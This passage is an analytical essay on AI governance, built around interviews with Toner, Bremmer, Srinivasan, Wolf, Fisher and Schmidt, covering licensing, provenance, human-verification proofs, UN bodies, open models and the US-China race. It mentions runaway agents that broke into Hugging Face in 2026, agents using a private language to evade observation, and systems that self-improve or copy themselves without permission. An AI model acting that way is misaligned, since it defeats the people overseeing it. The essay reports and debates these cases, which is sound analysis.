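Sidhu saw that companies might want to influence the rules in two opposite ways, either by calling everything proprietary and refusing to disclose it or by supporting rules that shut out future competitors. A licensing system would be especially open to the second, known as regulatory capture, because an established company can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a new one cannot. Altman had asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful models. Toner's reporting duty is less open to capture because it applies only to the largest developers and does not keep anyone out of the market.

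Toner accepted that lawmakers must talk to companies, since they can make serious mistakes if they don't understand the technology. But she wanted companies to have "a seat at the table and not 99 seats out of 100" (Podchaser's transcript; another machine transcript garbles this line), with independent organisations there to point out when companies are being self-serving. She gave her own research centre at Georgetown as an example of such an organisation. It started in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about the dangers of AI. That funding does not make its research wrong, but lawmakers need to know who pays for advice from outside the industry as well.

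In his closing remarks, Sidhu said that lawmakers and their staff lack expertise, while technologists have it but also have a profit motive. He concluded that the two groups must talk, and that policy can be "a check against perverse economic incentives" without holding back innovation. This is a sensible reply to people in technology who want nothing to do with government, but it is incomplete as a guide to policy because talking more could also give companies more influence. Toner's answer to that problem was to bring in other voices, but Sidhu left this out of his conclusion.

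India's withdrawn advisory, Sidhu's example of a bad rule, was narrower than his claim that it covered "every AI model". Issued on 1 March 2024, it told online platforms to get government permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested models, and a minister soon said it was not aimed at start-ups. After protests from founders and investors, the government dropped the permission requirement two weeks later and asked for warning labels instead. Sidhu was right that the rule was vague and impractical. The quick reversal suggests that governments can correct mistakes faster than Toner implied, and that the industry already has considerable influence when it objects.

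Sidhu ended by urging both sides to talk, "if only to avoid that Wall-E dystopia". He was referring to Toner's fear of a future like the one in *WALL-E*, where machines keep people fed and entertained while making most of the important decisions. Her proposals do little to prevent this, because reporting duties and safety tests are meant to detect dangerous abilities, whereas people in the film get what they want at each moment and end up with shallow lives.

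Sidhu's April 2025 interview with Eric Schmidt seems to be his most recent substantial public discussion of AI policy. According to Coconote's transcript, *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development*, Schmidt argued for putting guardrails on AI systems that act on their own rather than halting them. He added that he knew Sidhu agreed because they had discussed it. Sidhu did not object, and the position is consistent with what Sidhu had concluded a year earlier.

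### Enforcement without surveillance

Sidhu worried in both interviews that enforcing rules on AI could require watching everyone, which he described to Toner as "going full 1984". Toner suggested acting on the platforms where material spreads instead. A dangerous model is harder to find once Hugging Face stops offering it, and social networks can detect and suppress illegal images or political disinformation.

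She also saw promise in content provenance. A camera can attach a cryptographic signature to a photograph, a code that only the camera's secret key can produce and that anyone can check. If someone alters the file, the signature no longer matches. AI companies can label their images in a similar way. Toner did not expect a perfect solution, and the approach has clear gaps. Software can remove the signature, people using open models can choose not to add one, and a genuine photograph without a signature looks no different from a fake. Provenance records can also threaten privacy, for example if they identify someone who filmed police abuse.

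These measures avoid searching private computers, but they do not affect someone who uses a model on their own computer and never posts the result. They also require platforms to scan what users upload, which is a limited form of surveillance by companies.

Sidhu told Schmidt that the solution to preventing "1984" often sounds a lot like "1984", and asked how to stop terrorists and other groups from misusing AI without building a surveillance state. Schmidt answered that people need to prove their identity online because misinformation is now so easy to produce, but that the proof need not contain any details and could show only that someone is human. Sidhu suggested zero-knowledge proofs, and Schmidt agreed that they were the most obvious method.

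A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. In a simple version, Alice has a secret number x, and everyone knows y = gˣ, where g is a public number. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a huge prime, which makes it practically impossible to work out x from y. Alice proves that she knows x in three steps:

1. She picks a random number r and sends a = gʳ.
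2. The checker replies with a random number c.
3. She sends z = r + cx, and the checker confirms that gᶻ = a × yᶜ.

The equation holds because gʳ⁺ᶜˣ = gʳ × (gˣ)ᶜ. Someone who did not know x could not reliably answer an unpredictable c, and the random r hides x from the checker.

A proof of being human would use a more elaborate version. An organisation first checks that Alice is a person and puts a signed credential containing a secret number on her phone. When she joins a website, her phone proves that she holds a valid credential without showing which one, and combines the secret number with the website's name to make a tag. If she tries to open a second account there, the website receives the same tag. Other websites receive different tags, so websites cannot use the tags to link her accounts.

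Who should issue the credentials is a separate question from the mathematics. World, a project that Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to confirm that each person is a unique human. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting the scans in March 2024. A government could check passports instead, but that would exclude people without documents. Holders can also sell their credentials or let an AI system use them. If most websites required a credential, the issuer could shut a person out of much of the internet.

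Schmidt's solution also does not address Sidhu's question. It could limit armies of fake accounts, but a terrorist who misuses a model is human and would pass the test. Earlier, Schmidt had said that people must be able to observe communication between AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and should unplug agents that invent a private language. This would help with misuse as long as someone is watching the agents. But agents write emails and handle purchases for their owners, so recording everything they do also means recording their owners' lives. Sidhu did not raise this, and moved on to Schmidt's hopes for the technology.

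## International rules, open models and the race between the United States and China

A national law does little about a model that a company trains abroad, so Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, wanted countries to govern AI together. GZERO Media, which he also founded, pointed out that he was one of 39 experts on the UN's advisory body. TED recorded his interview with Sidhu on 10 September 2024, about a week before the UN published its plan, *Governing AI for Humanity*, so outside critics had not yet had a chance to read it.

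### Bremmer's technopolar world

Bremmer calls the digital world "technopolar", adapting the terms political scientists use for a world dominated by one state (unipolar) or two (bipolar). In GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, he defined a technopolar world as one in which technology companies effectively exert sovereignty over the rules of their own digital territory. For instance, a chatbot's owner decides which questions it refuses, and most governments learn of the decision afterwards.

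According to a machine summary of TED's video, Bremmer told Sidhu that companies follow their business models and so may neglect the poor, the global South and biodiversity. He also expected only a few companies and governments to have enough computing power, energy and water for advanced AI.

"Technopolar" describes what happens inside a product better than companies' relations with powerful states. Two American attorneys general obtained conditions from OpenAI before it restructured, and the US government decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Bremmer also described an obstacle that has little to do with company power. The United States and China each fear the other's lead in AI more than the technology itself, so both concentrate on going faster.

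### What the UN proposed and what it has set up

The advisory body made seven recommendations. The best known is an international scientific panel, modelled on the one for climate change, to assess what AI can do and where experts are unsure. Governments would meet regularly to discuss its findings. For poorer countries, the body proposed a network to share expertise, computing power and training data, and a global fund to help pay for it. It also wanted an exchange for technical standards, a framework for data and a small AI office within the UN.

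None of this would give the UN power over a company. Bremmer said the aim was a shared understanding of opportunities and risks, which would make effective governance possible later. That is a sensible response to the problem Toner described, that lawmakers cannot tell which experts to believe. But much of the evidence about AI is inside companies and goes out of date in months, whereas climate scientists mostly work from published data and produce a major assessment every five to seven years.

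Bremmer's own ideas went further. In 2023 he wrote an essay for *Foreign Affairs* with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. Bremmer said in a video that they wanted a "geotechnology stability board", through which governments and companies would respond together to dangerous disruptions, such as a cyberattack using AI. It would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. They also wanted the United States and China to discuss which capabilities were too dangerous to develop, as the Americans and Soviets had done with nuclear weapons. Both ideas came up in Sidhu's interview, but neither is among the UN body's seven recommendations. Both sets of proposals include the scientific panel.

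Bremmer compared AI with finance, where rival governments cooperate to prevent a crash that would hurt them all. The comparison works for some dangers, such as criminals using AI against banks, but not for military advantage, where one country may gain from the other's failure. Bremmer also wanted companies directly involved in governance, though without equal votes, because governments lack the companies' expertise. This risks regulatory capture, a concern Toner had raised with Sidhu.

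The UN has since set up the least demanding parts. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which United Nations University described as a regular exchange between governments, civil society, industry and academia. The assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The UN also has an Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking for $3 billion for the fund in February 2026, and nobody has set up a stability board.

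The panel and the dialogue cover only non-military uses of AI, so they leave out autonomous weapons, which Bremmer wanted countries to address together, and any arms race between the United States and China.

### Meta and Hugging Face on open models

Bremmer told Sidhu that he wanted "meaningful openness" in AI. But he said that most of the money was going elsewhere and that Meta was the company betting on open models. A month later, Sidhu interviewed Ragavan Srinivasan, the vice-president responsible for planning Meta's Llama models.

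In The TED AI Show's *How Meta wants to shape our digital future with open source AI* (2024), Srinivasan argued mainly that open models give users control. A business that uses a closed model usually sends its data to someone else's servers. A business that has the model's weights can keep private data on its own machines and adapt the model. Srinivasan gave the example of a drug company with valuable unpublished data, which could continue training Llama on that data or use the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, to teach a smaller model a particular task. The smallest versions could run in a browser without an internet connection.

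He was open about Meta's interests. Outside developers write tools and improvements that Meta can use, and a good free model forces competitors to cut prices. He also expected open systems to win in the end, as he said they had with web browsers.

Sidhu asked whether releasing models with no central authority was partly a way to stay ahead of regulators. Srinivasan said it was closer to the opposite, because governments that want their own national models come to Meta, which can then educate policymakers. This answer explains how openness gives Meta influence over governments, but not how a government could oversee copies of the models.

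His answer on misuse had a similar gap. Meta trains some safety into Llama itself and leaves the rest to Llama Guard, filters that check a model's inputs and outputs. Developers can set them differently for a college tutoring app than for a dating app. The filters help honest developers, but nobody has to install them, and someone with the weights can also train the model not to refuse dangerous requests. Sidhu called the approach sensible and did not raise either problem.

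Two weeks later, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used an early version of Llama to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta's terms prohibited military use. Meta said the use was unauthorised and the version outdated, but it could not take the model back.

Srinivasan also said that Meta was the only organisation that did the expensive initial training of such models and then released them, and Sidhu agreed. This was already wrong, because Alibaba and DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France had all released large models of their own by October 2024.

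Sidhu concluded that people should always hold Meta accountable, but that its openness "suggests a commitment to the public good". This was generous, since Meta's representative had just explained the commercial benefits of openness. Srinivasan had promised that Llama would stay open, but the promise was a form of self-governance, and Meta could change its mind. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025, but did not release those of a later model, Muse Spark, when it launched in April 2026.

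Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued in The TED AI Show's *How open-source AI will reshape power dynamics in tech* (2024) that openness can spread power and challenge the companies that dominate AI. Hugging Face first built a chatbot in private, then began sharing its work with a growing community of developers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has since questioned whether closed models are safer, and told Ksenia in *Hugging Face’s Clem Delangue* that talk of safety can be a cover for business interests. Hugging Face also has a business interest in openness, since it depends on people sharing models.

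The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 gives Delangue's view some support, because the agents responsible ran on OpenAI's own models, and keeping the weights private did not keep those models under control. But OpenAI could at least shut the agents down once it understood what they were doing, which the developer of an open model cannot do.

### Fisher on AI that soldiers can trust

Kathleen Fisher ran the AI and cybersecurity office at DARPA, the US defence research agency. In The TED AI Show's *How AI is changing national security* (2024), she described how her team tries to understand the state of AI around the world and discussed strategies for its possibilities and challenges.

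She had explained the main challenge in an earlier talk, which DARPA (2023) released as a podcast. Her office wanted AI systems that people could trust with their lives "and not be foolish to do so", even when an enemy is trying to deceive the systems. A system that recognises tanks reliably in tests may fail when someone paints a misleading pattern on one. Competition can worsen this problem by pushing a military to use a system before it works.

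Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, also wanted people to control military AI. He told Sidhu that a US rule, directive 3000.09, requires a "human in the loop". That overstates the rule, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not necessarily a person's approval for each strike.

### Schmidt's argument about a six-month lead

Sidhu interviewed Schmidt on stage at the TED2025 conference in Vancouver on 11 April 2025. Schmidt told the audience that he had bought a rocket company and still did military work. He has also founded a military drone business and was an early investor in Anthropic. Greater competition with China could bring such companies more government money. Sidhu, who had also worked at Google, did not ask about these interests.

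According to Coconote's transcript, Schmidt asked Sidhu to imagine two rivals on the way to superintelligence, one six months ahead of the other. His argument had four steps:

1. The leader uses AI to improve AI. A company with a thousand programmers creates a million artificial ones, so its progress gets faster and faster.
2. The rival concludes that it can never catch up, and that the leader will soon have the means to destroy it.
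3. The rival tries to steal the leader's code, then to plant spies, then to sabotage the model.
4. If all of this fails, it bombs the leader's data centre.

Schmidt said that people in nuclear-armed countries were already discussing such preemptive attacks, and that the world had "probably five years" to prepare. He also recalled a warning from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, that war with China would probably start by accident, as the First World War had.

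The argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Schmidt had published a month earlier with Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction. They argued that the threat of sabotage can also keep the peace, because a country that expects rivals to wreck its project has less reason to try for dominance. They recommended that governments make clear what would provoke an attack, build data centres away from cities and consider inspections. On stage, Schmidt concentrated on the danger and said little about how deterrence might prevent it.

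How much a six-month lead matters depends on the pace of progress. As an illustration, with figures that are not Schmidt's, if capability doubles every 12 months, a six-month lead makes the leader about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If capability doubles every three months, the leader is 4 times as capable. At either pace, the ratio stays constant over time, and the rival still reaches each level six months after the leader.

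The gap can widen only if progress accelerates. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and capability is inversely proportional to the time left before a country reaches superintelligence. When the leader has 12 months to go, the rival has 18, so the leader is 1.5 times as capable. When the leader has one month to go, the rival has seven, so the leader is seven times as capable. Even then, the rival reaches superintelligence only six months later, unless the leader uses that time to stop it.

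Schmidt's argument therefore depends on several assumptions:

- AI must greatly speed up AI research without running short of chips or electricity. Earlier in the interview, Schmidt had said that the United States needed another 90 gigawatts, the output of about 90 nuclear power plants, and had no realistic plan to build them.
- The leader's discoveries must not spread quickly. Schmidt himself said that American developers had immediately benefited from DeepSeek's more efficient methods.
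- Six months must be long enough to gain decisive power over a country that may have nuclear weapons.
- The rival must know roughly how far behind it is, and must believe that an attack would work and be worth the risk of retaliation.

Critics have focused on the last assumption. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas Schmidt and his co-authors describe countries that would strike first to stop a research project. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that countries would struggle to agree on what justifies an attack, to see when a rival had reached that point and to be sure that an attack would stop the rival. Hendrycks and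 Adam Khoja later replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that deterrence does not need perfect information or exact limits. That is true of deterrence in general, but uncertainty is more dangerous when waiting too long could mean permanent defeat.

The evidence on the first assumption has strengthened since the interview. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. In another November assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR found that the length of task AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a country with a six-month lead would have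 models that can complete tasks about 3.2 times as long. But task length is only one measure of capability, and this lead would not necessarily make the country three times as powerful.

Data centres have also turned out to be realistic targets. Iranian drones damaged Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, although those strikes were part of a wider war and not an attempt to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence.

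### Sidhu's two challenges

Sidhu challenged Schmidt on two points. He first asked about Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had told the same conference that laboratories should stop developing agents that act on their own. Schmidt called Bengio's concerns legitimate but said that "stopping things in a globally competitive market doesn't really work". He preferred guardrails, such as unplugging any system that improves itself beyond human control, gets direct access to weapons or copies itself without permission.

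Competition weakens this answer as well. A country that unplugs a self-improving system loses time to one that leaves it running, and in Schmidt's own scenario, six months could be decisive. His guardrails therefore need some agreement between rivals, just as a halt would. Sidhu did not point this out, or mention that Bengio had proposed an alternative to agents, an AI system that would make predictions without pursuing goals of its own. It could help scientists and check whether an agent's next action was likely to be dangerous.

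A rule to shut down a dangerous system is also useless unless someone recognises the danger in time and is willing to act, as OpenAI's delay in stopping its runaway agents in 2026 showed.

Sidhu also challenged Schmidt's view that the United States should embrace open models, asking whether this would give capabilities to adversaries and speed up their work. Schmidt called it a "wicked" problem. Much of the technology industry depends on open research and software, including Google's, but he had no solution for a dangerous model that reached a future Osama bin Laden. He said the industry's consensus was that open models were "not quite at the point of national or global danger", though they might get there.

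That answer was honest, but it didn't say what should happen when they do. Toner's adaptation buffer is one approach. If open models stay some months behind the best closed ones, governments have those months to prepare, though the delay may shrink as progress accelerates.

Schmidt also predicted that China would probably lead in open models unless something changed, and China now leads. Amazon presented its open model Ergo, released in December 2026, as an American alternative to Chinese models, but China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two coding tests, according to *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (The Rundown AI, December 2026). The strongest closed models are still American. Sidhu's question now applies in both directions, since American developers can build on Chinese work, and a US ban on releasing open models would not remove Chinese ones from the internet.

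### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Schmidt told Sidhu that he and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, were holding unofficial talks with the Chinese at Kissinger's request. The Chinese raised American restrictions on advanced chips more than any other issue. This is a reason to doubt that safety talks can stay separate from trade. Chips limit how fast China can develop AI, so a concession on them that reassures Beijing may look to Washington like giving away the American lead.

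Official contact has grown since then. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel resembles what Bremmer asked for in 2023, a way for the two governments to talk before a crisis. It could also reduce the risk of the accidental war that worried Kissinger, which might start, for example, if one country mistook a runaway agent for a deliberate attack.

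Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). Neither government has publicly accepted limits on how fast it develops AI, or inspections that would let the other see how far ahead it is.
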